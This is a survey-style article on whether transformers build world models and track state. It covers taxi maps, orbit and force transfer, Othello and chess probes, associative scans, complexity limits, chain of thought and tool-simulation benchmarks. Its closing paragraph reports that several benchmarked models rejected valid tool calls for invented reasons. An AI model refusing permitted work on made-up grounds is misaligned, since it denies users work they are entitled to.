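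### A good map and a poor sense of position

A low compression score doesn't necessarily mean that the network's map is bad, because the score depends partly on the cut-off, which Balogh and Jelasity criticise as arbitrary. When Vafa and colleagues lowered the cut-off from 1% to 0.01%, compression for the random-walk network rose from 0.46 to 0.79 in those runs, and recall hardly fell. At 0.0001%, compression reached 0.99 but recall dropped to 0.11, so no setting was perfect on both measures.

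The amount of training matters too. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that performance had not levelled off after one pass through the random walks. After six passes, an ordinary transformer reached 0.65 for compression and completed 85% of routes with random detours on 75% of turns. They also trained a network to predict its own next internal state from the current one and the next token. That network reached 0.71 for compression and completed 95% of the routes.

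In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the original random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from many rides that passed through it. They then identified the taxi's position on new rides by finding the nearest average. This worked at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

To check that the network uses this code, they "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the code for its actual position and adding the code for another intersection one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the network then predicted the move that reached the destination from the new position, against 8% when they used codes for random intersections. They also trained a probe for each direction of travel to predict the next intersection from the current activations. These probes were right for 89.2% of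 legal moves, even at intersections left out of their training. The network therefore encodes much of the transition rule as well as the list of places.

Most of the network's illegal turns come from errors in how it represents its position. The network packs thousands of intersection codes into a small part of its activation space, so the codes overlap. On a long ride, far from the destination, the signal for the true position weakens and the code for another intersection can become stronger. The network then makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. The training data contained almost no such rides. Training rides typically began 9 moves from their destination, compared with 32 in the map-drawing test.

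The same problem affects the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. Both routes decoded to the correct intersection in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the position still decoded correctly. The test result therefore depended largely on how difficult the continuation was. But strengthening the correct position signal throughout the ride raised compression only from 0.52 to 0.69, so this explanation may not be complete.

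The evidence still indicates that the networks trained on efficient routes lack a map. The same method reliably found only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-paths network and 17.1% in the noisy-paths one. These networks do represent the direction of the destination, which may be most of what they need on a normal trip. For the random-walk network, the evidence now favours a good map and unreliable tracking of position. A passenger could get an illegal turn with either problem, but the difference affects the remedy, since longer training rides might fix the tracking.

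### From orbits to forces

All these tests use the task that the network was trained on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a network carries over to a new task. Kepler's laws predict where planets will be, but Newton's laws also apply to problems that have nothing to do with orbits. If a network has learned the underlying state, it should need only a few examples to give sensible answers about a new quantity that depends on that state.

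Their *inductive bias probe* measures this. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some answers when the data leave several open. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a candidate world model, which assigns a state $\phi(x)$ to each input $x$.
2. Invent many small datasets $D$ in which the output depends only on the state. For Othello, this means giving each board a random label, 0 or 1.
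3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset, and record its predictions $\hat m_D(x)$ for new inputs.
4. Check whether inputs with the same state get the same prediction, and whether inputs with different states get different ones.

For yes-or-no outputs, the two scores before rescaling are

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big), \qquad \text{D-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) \neq \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

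They play the same roles as compression and distinction, but for what the network learns next.

The main experiment used a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next position almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. The researchers then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as $F = G m_1 m_2 / r^2$. Its force predictions for our solar system were poor when it was given 1% of the true forces as examples. The researchers also fine-tuned it on a larger set of systems and used *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its answers followed. One sample of systems gave $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance, and each of the other four samples gave a different formula.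 A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law on all five samples, so the task was feasible.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied in *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026) that the failure came from how the network was set up. They identified three problems.

The first is tokenization. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so it started training with no information about which bins were close together. Even after training, the best linear readout of a bin's position from its code had an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. A network that represents position this imprecisely can't calculate $r$ accurately. Using fewer bins helps, as does inputting the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

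Using ordinary numbers makes the predictions unstable. When the network runs on its own predictions, small errors grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues largely fixed this by adding noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from imperfect inputs.

The last problem is the length of the context. For a small time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws need only the two latest positions:

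$$\vec r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\vec r(t) - \vec r(t-\Delta t) + \Delta t^2\, \vec a(t), \qquad \vec a = -GM\,\frac{\vec r}{\lVert \vec r \rVert^3}$$

A network with 100 past positions can instead fit an ellipse and follow it. Probes suggest that it does. With a context of 100, they recovered the shape of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. With a context of two, the $R^2$ was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force.

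The reply shows that the original set-up had avoidable flaws, but it leaves the question of transfer open, because Liu and colleagues did not repeat the fine-tuning test and all their simulated planets orbit a sun with the same pull. Their figure of 0.999 is also slightly weaker evidence for Newtonian forces than it appears. The equation above can be rearranged to give the acceleration as a weighted sum of three successive positions. If a layer holds the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next, a linear probe could read off the components of the force whether or not the network uses them.

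The "Keplerian" network also made better predictions over long horizons, because fitting a curve to many points averages out noise. It should do worse when somebody acts on the system. If a rocket pushes the planet, the old ellipse no longer fits, but the push can be added to a calculation based on forces. Liu and colleagues expect mechanistic models to generalise better for similar reasons, but they present this as speculation.

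### Judging a position by its legal moves

If a network doesn't extrapolate from the state, it may be using a coarser grouping of states. Vafa and colleagues found that Othello networks tend to group boards that allow the same next moves. When they fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This grouping can be useful. In the taxi network, intersections with the same legal turns have similar codes, so confusing two of them often does no immediate harm.

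Their Othello scores call for some caution, because the test, which used a hundred random labels, missed something useful that the transformer had evidently gained from training. On whether the same board gets the same prediction, the trained transformer scored 0.70 and an untrained one 0.71. But when they fine-tuned both to predict which player had more discs, the trained network was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%.

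A test can also use legal moves. Researchers have used chess to study state tracking since at least *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), partly because its notation lets them ask a model about the board with simple prompts. Scoring a predicted board by counting the correct squares can mislead, because some squares matter much more than others. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues point out in *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) that a board missing one king is still more than 98% correct, although no real game could continue from it.

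They therefore compare what can happen next. Let $S$ be the true position and $\tilde S$ the predicted one. Their method plays $m$ random legal moves from $\tilde S$ and checks whether the same moves are legal from $S$, which gives precision. Doing it the other way round gives recall:

$$p_m = P(\text{legal from } S \mid \text{random play from } \tilde S), \qquad r_m = P(\text{legal from } \tilde S \mid \text{random play from } S)$$

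With $m = 1$, a wrong board would get a perfect score if it happened to allow the right next moves. Larger values of $m$ expose more of the differences, as longer continuations do in the Connect-4 example.

Harang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the moves of 10,000 real games, each cut off after 5 to 50 moves, and asked it to write down the resulting position. With $m = 4$, average precision was about 0.6 for the shortest games and 0.015 for the longest. If each of the four moves was equally likely to be legal, that likelihood fell from about 88% to 35% per move. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but Harang and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the prompt, including whether it lets the model reason before answering.

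Familiar games can hide this kind of failure. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained small networks to output the complete position after every move, and counted an answer as wrong if any part was wrong. On ordinary human games, performance had largely levelled off by about 18 million parameters. On random legal games of the same length, designs still performed differently at about 43 million, the largest size they tried. The rules are the same, but a network can't rely on common openings and typical arrangements of pieces when the moves are random.

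### From small transformers to frontier models

A high rate of plausible next steps can't establish that a model tracks the state, whatever the model's size. But the scores of the taxi, orbit and Othello networks don't carry over to frontier models. Each of those networks was trained on only one kind of sequence, and the taxi results changed greatly with the choice of routes and the length of training. A frontier model is trained on street maps, physics textbooks and chess manuals. It can also write down the state before it answers, or write a program to compute it, whereas the taxi network had to produce each turn in a single forward pass.

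Direct tests of general-purpose models are few and already dated. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the seating completely. The compression test used two sets of clues that left the same seatings possible, and asked whether up to five further statements were compatible with each set. GPT-4 passed for only 21% of states. The scoring is strict, since a single inconsistent pair of answers means failure. A model that misjudged about one statement in six at random would also score around 21%, so the result shows that GPT-4's judgments were unreliable, but not necessarily that its internal model of the seating was distorted.

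The 2025 study also tested three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Vafa and colleagues gave each model 450 positions of a planet, with the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models had surely seen Newton's law in training, and within one solar system the force depends only on distance, so ten values are enough for a solver who thinks of gravity. But the researchers called the numbers "outcomes" in the prompt and didn't tell the models that they were forces. The models may therefore have learned the law but failed to recognise that it applied. The test was also small, covering only five solar systems.

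The full tests are difficult to run on today's best models. The compression and distinction tests require the probability of each token, and the inductive bias probe requires a hundred or so rounds of fine-tuning. As with probing, outsiders rarely have the access to do this with the strongest systems. Asking a model to write out its predicted state, as Harang and colleagues did, requires only ordinary access, so it is the easiest of these methods to repeat on each new model.

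## How a transformer updates state, and what writing it down adds

A conventional simulator keeps one copy of the state and overwrites it after every action. Recurrent networks similarly revise a fixed-size block of numbers with each new token. A *transformer*, the design behind nearly all large language models, instead gives each token its own column of activations, with one entry per layer. At each layer, an operation called *attention* adds to each column a weighted mix of the previous layer's activations from that column and earlier ones, and a small network then processes each column separately.

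Information therefore moves only up through the layers and towards the end of the text. To represent the situation after the fiftieth move, the last column has to combine information from the whole text in a fixed number of layers. The key-value cache doesn't change this, because its stored columns stay the same when a new move arrives.

The obvious way for a transformer to track a state is to apply one move per layer, which limits it to about as many moves as it has layers. Pythia-160M, a small open language model, has 12 layers, so it could follow about 12 moves this way.

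### Composing four swaps

Researchers usually study this problem with shuffled objects. Put objects A to E in positions 1 to 5 and make four swaps.

| Move | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1. Swap positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2. Swap positions 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3. Swap positions 1 and 4 | D C A B E |
| 4. Swap positions 4 and 5 | D C A E B |

Each line of the table depends on the one before, so this method takes four steps. But you can also work out what moves 3 and 4 do together without knowing the order before move 3. They send whatever is in position 1 to position 5, 4 to 1, and 5 to 4. Moves 1 and 2 combine in the same way, leaving two larger moves to join.

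| Starting position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where moves 1 and 2 send it | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Where moves 3 and 4 send it | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Where all four send it | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The last row puts A in position 3, B in 5, C in 2, D in 1 and E in 4, which gives the order D C A E B again. The two pairs don't depend on each other, so a network can combine each pair in the same layer and join the two results in the next.

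This method is an *associative scan*. It works because grouping doesn't affect the result of a series of moves: $a_1a_2a_3a_4 = (a_1a_2)(a_3a_4)$. Let $C_l(t)$ be the combined move that the column for move $t$ holds at layer $l$, starting from the single move $C_0(t) = a_t$. The rule is

$$C_l(t) = C_{l-1}\big(t - 2^{l-1}\big) \cdot C_{l-1}(t)$$

Each layer doubles the number of moves a column covers, so $n$ moves take about $\log_2 n$ layers. A hundred moves take 7 layers and a million take 20.

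A network that tracks objects this way can reach the right final order without running a rollout. In the example, it doesn't use the order after move 3 to find the order after move 4. But each column has to record what a stretch of moves would do to *every* possible starting state. Five numbers are enough for five objects. The three-block world would need a table with 22 entries, and no network could hold a table of all chess positions. The scan is therefore practical only where the world is small or the combined effect of many moves has a short description.

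### What trained networks do

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for the scan in Pythia and GPT-2 models. They generated a million sequences of 100 shuffles, using three objects in some experiments and five in others, and trained the models to give the order of the objects after every shuffle. A shuffle could be any rearrangement, not just a swap.

They predicted how each possible algorithm would affect two measurements. One measurement used a probe to read the current order from each layer. If the network applied one shuffle per layer, the longest sequence the probe could handle would grow steadily with depth. If the network used a scan, that length would double at each layer.

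The other measurement was *activation patching*, which shows where in the network a piece of information is at each layer:

1. Run the network on a sequence of shuffles and save its activations.
2. Change the first shuffle and run the network again, which gives a different final order.
3. During this second run, overwrite the activations at one layer, from the start of the sequence up to position $t$, with the saved ones.
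4. Check whether the original answer comes back.

In the early layers of a scan, restoring a few positions is enough because the effect of the first shuffle is still near the start of the sequence. In deeper layers, that effect has moved further along, so the stretch of positions that must be restored grows exponentially with depth.

Both measurements were consistent with the scan. Li and colleagues found no sign of networks applying shuffles one at a time. They also found no network that solved the whole problem in a constant number of layers, although such a method exists for three objects.

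Some networks first worked out in their early layers whether the final order was an *even* or *odd* rearrangement, then used a scan to choose among the orders that remained. A rearrangement is even if it takes an even number of swaps to produce, and odd otherwise. Whether the final order is even or odd depends only on how many of the shuffles were odd, so a network can compute it without tracking any object's position. The four swaps above, for example, make an even rearrangement, which rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders.

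The evidence for the shortcut is quite direct. In the parity-first networks, a probe could read the parity from early layers. In the scan-only networks, it could do so only at the last layer or not at all. With three objects, three of the six possible orders have each parity, so a probe should give the correct order a probability of 1/3 if the network encodes only the parity. In the parity-first networks, the probability was about 1/3 from around the second layer. Some early attention heads in these networks also gave extra weight to odd shuffles. One did so at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the scan-only networks went above 6%.

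Both kinds of network were almost perfect up to roughly the length of their training sequences, and then accuracy fell steeply. Scan-only networks started getting the order and its parity wrong at the same length, while parity-first networks got the order wrong first, so at some lengths they gave wrong orders that still had the right parity. The scan-only networks generally handled longer sequences. When the researchers lengthened the training sequences in stages, scan-only networks that had reached 25 shuffles could already handle 50, but parity-first networks could not.

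Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which method a network learned. Model size had little effect. GPT-2 models split about evenly, while Pythia models tended to learn the plain scan if they had already been trained on ordinary text and the parity shortcut if they hadn't. Networks that were first trained to predict parity were more likely to learn the shortcut. Two networks with the same score on sequences of ordinary length can therefore use different methods, one of which fails sooner as sequences get longer.

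Li and colleagues warn that other mechanisms could produce the same measurements. Their networks were specially trained on shuffles, so they also leave open whether language models use a scan to follow a story or a program.

### The limit of a fixed number of layers

A scan needs more layers as the sequence grows, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Complexity theory can help determine whether a cleverer method would avoid this problem.

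The theory compares networks with *circuits*, which are arrangements of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output, or the number of operations that must happen one after another. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant and their number of gates grows only polynomially with the length of the input. The gates compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority", and can take any number of inputs.

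Without a chain of thought, a transformer can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), outlines the proof, which replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit. Because the number of layers is constant, the combined circuit also has constant depth. Attention averages over many positions, which requires $\mathsf{TC}^0$'s majority gates.

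The result assumes that the network stores each number in about $\log n$ bits for an input of length $n$, enough to give every position its own number. If the number of bits stays constant as inputs grow, the limit drops to $\mathsf{AC}^0$, the same class without majority gates. Circuits in $\mathsf{AC}^0$ provably can't compute parity on inputs of every length, so at constant precision even the parity shortcut must fail once inputs are long enough.

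Tracking three shuffled objects is in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, because a circuit can keep one count modulo 2 and another modulo 3. David Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking five is as hard as any problem in $\mathsf{NC}^1$, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows like $\log n$ and whose gates take two inputs. If a constant-depth $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuit could track five objects, $\mathsf{TC}^0$ would contain all of $\mathsf{NC}^1$.

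Most theorists think that it doesn't, but this is a conjecture. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), which studies when transformers can do without a chain of thought, lists it as its only unproved assumption. It also notes that the problem is just as hard when every shuffle is even, so the parity shortcut halves the number of possible orders but doesn't make the rest of the problem any easier.

All this may seem to conflict with the experiments, in which small networks tracked five objects through about 100 shuffles. It doesn't, because the theorem rules out a single network that works at *every* length. How long a sequence can a given network handle? *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) gives a guarantee for any problem that a finite automaton can solve, which includes shuffling. Some transformer of depth $d$ solves it for inputs up to length $n$ whenever

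$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5 \le d$$

That is 45 layers for a thousand moves and 85 for a million. The formula is conservative, since it guarantees only two moves for 12 layers, far fewer than trained networks of that depth have managed. So for sequences of realistic length, a shortage of layers isn't obviously what limits a large model.

A network can also get more depth by running the same layers several times, which is called *looping*. *Padding* adds blank tokens to the input, giving the network more columns to compute in. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that a fixed-depth transformer with polynomially many blank tokens can solve all the problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and no others. If the number of loops grows like $\log^d n$, the padded transformer can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{TC}^d$, where circuit depth grows at the same rate. Padding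 with about $\log n$ loops is enough to track five objects.

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that these results hardly depend on the type of attention or the width of the network. They do depend on precision, since padding reaches only $\mathsf{AC}^0$ with a constant number of bits. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that padding adds workspace, while looping adds steps that can build on one another.

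### The chain of thought as memory

Written tokens do both. Unlike a blank, each one is the result of a complete forward pass, and every later pass can read it, so the chain of thought serves as the memory that the transformer lacks. Suppose a model writes "B C A D E" after the second swap. To get the next line, it only has to apply the third swap to those five letters, which takes the same small number of layers no matter how many swaps came before.

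This memory has one peculiarity, which is that the model can add to it but never erase anything. Proofs that transformers with a chain of thought can carry out any computation have to deal with this. They imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The model writes down each symbol and each movement of the head. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how it then recovers the symbol now under the head:

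1. Add up all the movements so far to find where the head is.
2. Find the most recent step at which the head was in the same place.
3. Read the symbol that the machine wrote at that step.

A person could find a key the same way, by searching a list of every item moved between boxes for the last line that mentions the key. The chain therefore needs to record only what each action changes, not the whole state, provided that the model looks up the changes correctly.

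The number of written steps determines how much the chain adds. The following results assume numbers of about $\log n$ bits, and the last two rows also assume an idealised form of attention that averages over only the best-matching positions.

| Steps written for an input of length $n$ | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
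| About $n$ | Everything a finite automaton can, including shuffles of five objects, but nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| Polynomially many | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A short chain of thought therefore doesn't help in the worst case. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) concludes that many sequential problems may need a number of steps proportional to the length of the input. For shuffling, that means writing out the state roughly once per move.

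The chain can also make up for low precision. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a transformer whose numbers have a constant number of bits can use $T$ written steps to solve anything that a circuit with $T$ gates can solve, if its columns widen slightly as inputs get longer. Consistent with this, writing out steps in the paper's experiments greatly improved accuracy on shuffling and other sequential tasks, especially in networks with few layers.

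### Overwriting and swapping

Ordinary text rarely describes hundreds of shuffles, so a limit on tracking them might not matter much in practice. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state tracking into four levels of difficulty, which are easiest to see in the variables of a computer program.

| Kind of update | Example | How to find the current value |
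|---|---|---|
| Write once | `let x = 4` | Find the line that sets x |
| Overwrite | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | Find the last line that sets x |
| Change relative to the old value | `x = x + 5` | Add up every change since x was last set |
| Swap | `x, y = y, x` | Follow the value through every swap |

Attention is well suited to finding a particular earlier line, which is all that simple cases of writing once and overwriting require. Swaps are harder because changing any one of them can change the answer. If $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ differ, a transformer with idealised attention and about $\log n$ bits of precision can handle every kind of update except unrestricted swapping. Under a stricter assumption about precision, which researchers think better describes the problems that transformers can learn to solve at any length, it also can't solve some problems built from overwriting.

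The researchers trained networks with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tested them on up to 64,000. Transformers learned to track overwritten variables at the training lengths, and the better of two versions could still do so at about ten times those lengths. The transformers didn't fully learn the tasks with swaps, even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that revises a stored matrix after each token, was perfect on the three easier kinds of task up to 64,000 updates. It also learned swaps at the training lengths, and one version handled them at about ten times those lengths.

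Oddly, these transformers failed at swaps even though much smaller ones had learned to shuffle five objects. The training probably explains part of the difference. Li and colleagues gave their networks the correct order after every shuffle, whereas the larger transformers had to learn from the final values alone. Being able to represent a solution doesn't help a network much if the training data contain little information about the intermediate states.

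The benchmark also included Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, Sol and Luna. All four did well when values were written once or overwritten. On relative changes and swaps, their accuracy fell to chance as inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The $\mathsf{TC}^0$ limit doesn't explain this, since reasoning models can write out intermediate values. The final scores don't show whether a model wrote out every value and made a mistake or tried to skip steps.

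Such updates also occur outside artificial tests. The researchers took short Python functions from CRUXEval, a benchmark of code understanding, and counted the steps at which changing a variable could affect the output. Many functions had very few such steps and many others had a lot, so predicting what real code does involves both easy and hard tracking.

### Possible and learned

The limits on fixed-depth transformers apply whatever the weights are, so more training can't remove them. But they concern inputs of unbounded length, so they don't determine whether a particular model can track thirty moves without writing down the intermediate steps. A model that fails at thirty may simply have learned a poor method.

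The positive results prove only that suitable weights exist, meaning that some transformer writes the correct state after every move and so simulates the process faithfully. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that this doesn't directly imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. The networks that relied on parity, for example, did well in training with a method that broke down sooner on longer inputs.

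The constructions also assume that every written token is correct, whereas a trained model may read back its own mistakes. In a shuffling problem, the text specifies exactly what each move does. When a model has to supply the transition rule itself, extra steps of computation can't correct a wrong rule.

A model can also write a chain of thought without recording any states in it. If the chain only repeats the swaps from the question ("swap 1 and 2, swap 2 and 3, swap 1 and 4"), the model still has to combine them all in a single forward pass to name the final order, much as if it had written blanks.

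## Predicting the result of a single action

A rollout can only be as reliable as its individual steps. To test a single step, researchers give a model the true state and an action, ask for the next state, and compare the answer with what the real environment does. The share of transitions the model predicts correctly is its *one-step fidelity*. Each test starts from the true state, so earlier mistakes can't affect the result.

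### GPT-4 and the text games

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 this way on ByteSized32, a collection of small text games about everyday and scientific situations such as running a bath or mixing paint. Each game is a program, so it can print its complete state as a list of objects and their properties. The researchers collected 76,369 transitions from 31 games and tested GPT-4 on 2,954 of them. The prompt contained the current state, the action and, in most conditions, the rules of the game.

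They divided each transition into two parts. If a player turns on a tap above a cup, the tap changes from off to on, which is an *action-driven* change. The cup then fills with water, which is an *environment-driven* change. With $c$ for the text that explains the game, the two parts are

$$s^{\text{act}}_{t+1} = F_{\text{act}}(c, s_t, a_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = F_{\text{env}}(c, s^{\text{act}}_{t+1})$$

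GPT-4 had to write out the complete next state in some runs and only the changes from the current state in others. The table gives its best accuracy in any condition.

| What GPT-4 had to predict | When something changes | When nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Action-driven part | 77.1% | 90.2% |
| Environment-driven part | 49.7% | 93.8% |
| Both parts at once | 59.9% | 73.9% |

Predicting both parts at once was easier on average than predicting an environment-driven change, because many actions, such as picking up an apple, cause no further change. When both parts changed, GPT-4 often left the environment-driven properties unchanged, including some it predicted correctly when given only that part. It handled most simple on/off properties well. Its errors were concentrated in properties that require arithmetic or background knowledge, such as a temperature or a camera's aperture.

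With rules written by a person, having GPT-4 write only the differences raised accuracy from 63.5% to 73.9% when nothing changed, but lowered it from 59.9% to 51.6% when something did. Removing the rules lowered the best score for action-driven changes only slightly, to 70.8%, but halved the best score for environment-driven changes. GPT-4 could apparently guess what turning on a tap does without the rules, but it needed them to work out what happened next.

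Four of the researchers also tried the task and scored 80%, compared with 49% for GPT-4. They used the five games on which GPT-4 had done worst and chose transitions so that GPT-4 would be right about half the time. The comparison therefore shows that people can do the task, but not how far behind GPT-4 was in general.

Models with similar overall accuracy can differ widely in how well they predict changes. In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model with only 1.5 billion parameters on the same games. Its overall accuracy was 63.2%, close to the 64.8% they list for GPT-4. It was more accurate than GPT-4 when the state stayed the same, but when the state changed, it was right only 33.8% of the time, against 51.6% for GPT-4.

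### Tools with their code supplied

Developers now use language models to imitate software so that AI agents can practise without the real software. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for example, describes a model that predicts what an agent will see next in seven kinds of environment, including search engines and computer terminals. This section examines how accurately general-purpose models make such predictions.

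Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, collected 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments, such as a system for managing investment funds. For each call, the model receives the stored data before the call, the call itself and the tool's program code. It has to predict the tool's reply $\hat o$ and a list of changes to the stored data, $\hat\Delta$. The real code supplies the correct reply $o$ and the correct new state $s'$. The researchers score the two predictions separately:

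$$\text{reply match} = \mathbf{1}[\hat o = o], \qquad \text{state match} = \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{Apply}(s, \hat\Delta) = s']$$

Both scores require an exact match. A single wrong value in the new state makes the whole prediction wrong.

The test covered seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. State match was 99 to 100% on the 100 calls that changed nothing, but 10 to 23% on the 300 that changed something. Turning on reasoning raised the latter range only to 19 to 25%. Most of the improvement came from DeepSeek-V3.2, which rose from 10% to 19%, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 22.7%.

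A model that always returned an empty list of changes would score 100% on unchanged states, so the near-perfect score there is less impressive than it looks. The scores on changed states also depend on how many changes each call makes, and half the calls in the original benchmark make three to six. Liu and colleagues therefore built a second set of 1,300 calls, with 100 for each number of changes from 0 to 12.

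Strict scoring makes some decline in accuracy inevitable as the number of changes grows. If a model got each change right 65% of the time, independently of the others, it would get both changes right in 42% of two-change calls and all five right in 12% of five-change calls. The last column of the table shows $0.65^k$ for $k$ changes, beside the measured results.

| Number of changes | State match, lowest to highest model | State match, median model | Expected at 65% per change |
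|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 53–81% | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 22–39% | 36% | 42% |
| 3 | 0–30% | 27% | 27% |
| 4 | 11–19% | 17% | 18% |
| 5 | 1–6% | 5% | 12% |
| 6 | 3–9% | 6% | 8% |
| 7 | 6–24% | 19% | 5% |
| 8 | 0–7% | 4% | 3% |
| 12 | 0–10% | 6% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues call the fall a "state-change cliff" and describe a qualitative breakdown once about five things have to change. But up to four changes, the median result is close to what a constant error rate would produce, so most of this decline can be explained without a breakdown. Beyond four changes the pattern is irregular, and the rise at seven probably comes from repetitive updates. In the original benchmark, nearly all the successes on large updates were calls that supplied the new values for a single record or calls such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar, where a model that gets one entry right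 will usually get them all right.

### One password check, field by field

One of the original 400 calls, `verify_otp`, checks a one-time password. The correct result changes five fields. In this table, a dash means the model missed the change or gave the wrong value.

| Model | Verified flag | Time of last verification | Attempt field | Used flag | Session field | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
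| Qwen3.5-397B | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5 | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

All seven models scored zero for state match, although some answers were much closer than others. Qwen got four fields right and correctly predicted that the fifth would change, but the time it gave was 34 seconds later than the real one. GPT-5.4 predicted no changes.

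The tool records the clock time when it runs, and the prompt doesn't include that time, so a model could only have got it right by luck. With that field excluded, the seven models got 19 of 28 changes right, or 68%. Even then, only Qwen would have predicted the complete new state.

### How much of the drop is real?

Liu and colleagues acknowledge the clock problem in their own notation, where the new state depends on a third input:

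$$s' = T(s, a; \xi)$$

Here $\xi$ stands for values that exist only when the program runs, such as the time, which some tools also use to generate labels for new records. The model receives $s$ and $a$ but not $\xi$. If a state is everything that affects what happens next, the time is part of it, so the benchmark doesn't give the model the full state.

According to an appendix, 23 to 28% of the calls with three or more changes that a model got wrong involved at least one runtime value, depending on the model. Runtime values can therefore explain at most that share of the failures. GPT-5.4 got 202 of the 250 calls in this group wrong, and 28% of those failures involved a runtime value. If all of those were correct instead, its accuracy would rise from 19% to about 42%. For the six models in the appendix, accuracy would rise from between 8 and 19% to between 30 and 42%.

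So runtime values explain at most about a quarter of the failures on these larger updates. The true share is probably lower, because a prediction with a wrong time often contains other mistakes, as six of the seven did for `verify_otp`. Even without those failures, at least 58 to 70% of the calls would still be wrong. The appendix doesn't count calls with one or two changes, but the same problem occurs there. One two-change call marks a task as completed and records the completion time, so the model couldn't match it exactly.

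Runtime values may also explain why scores are so low at exactly five changes. On the original benchmark, a small 4-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained for this task matched the new state for 40% of calls with four changes and 2% of those with five. One additional change shouldn't lower the score that much, but having many clock values among the five-change calls could.

The clock and the scoring don't explain all the errors. When a call made three or more changes, including an addition to the stored data, models that got the state wrong left out the addition in 68 to 79% of cases. In a call that returned equipment, four models gave the equipment a plausible status that didn't appear in the code. GPT-5.4 got all four ordinary updates in that call right and failed only because the label of a new log entry was generated at run time.

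Some models also rejected valid calls for made-up reasons. The prompt for the task-completion call gave the task's status as "in progress", but DeepSeek replied that it was already completed, Gemini that another task had to be finished first, and MiniMax that the task didn't exist. In another case, GPT-5.4, Gemini and GLM-5 rejected wildlife sightings because they treated a latitude of 38.75 as invalid, although the tool accepted it.

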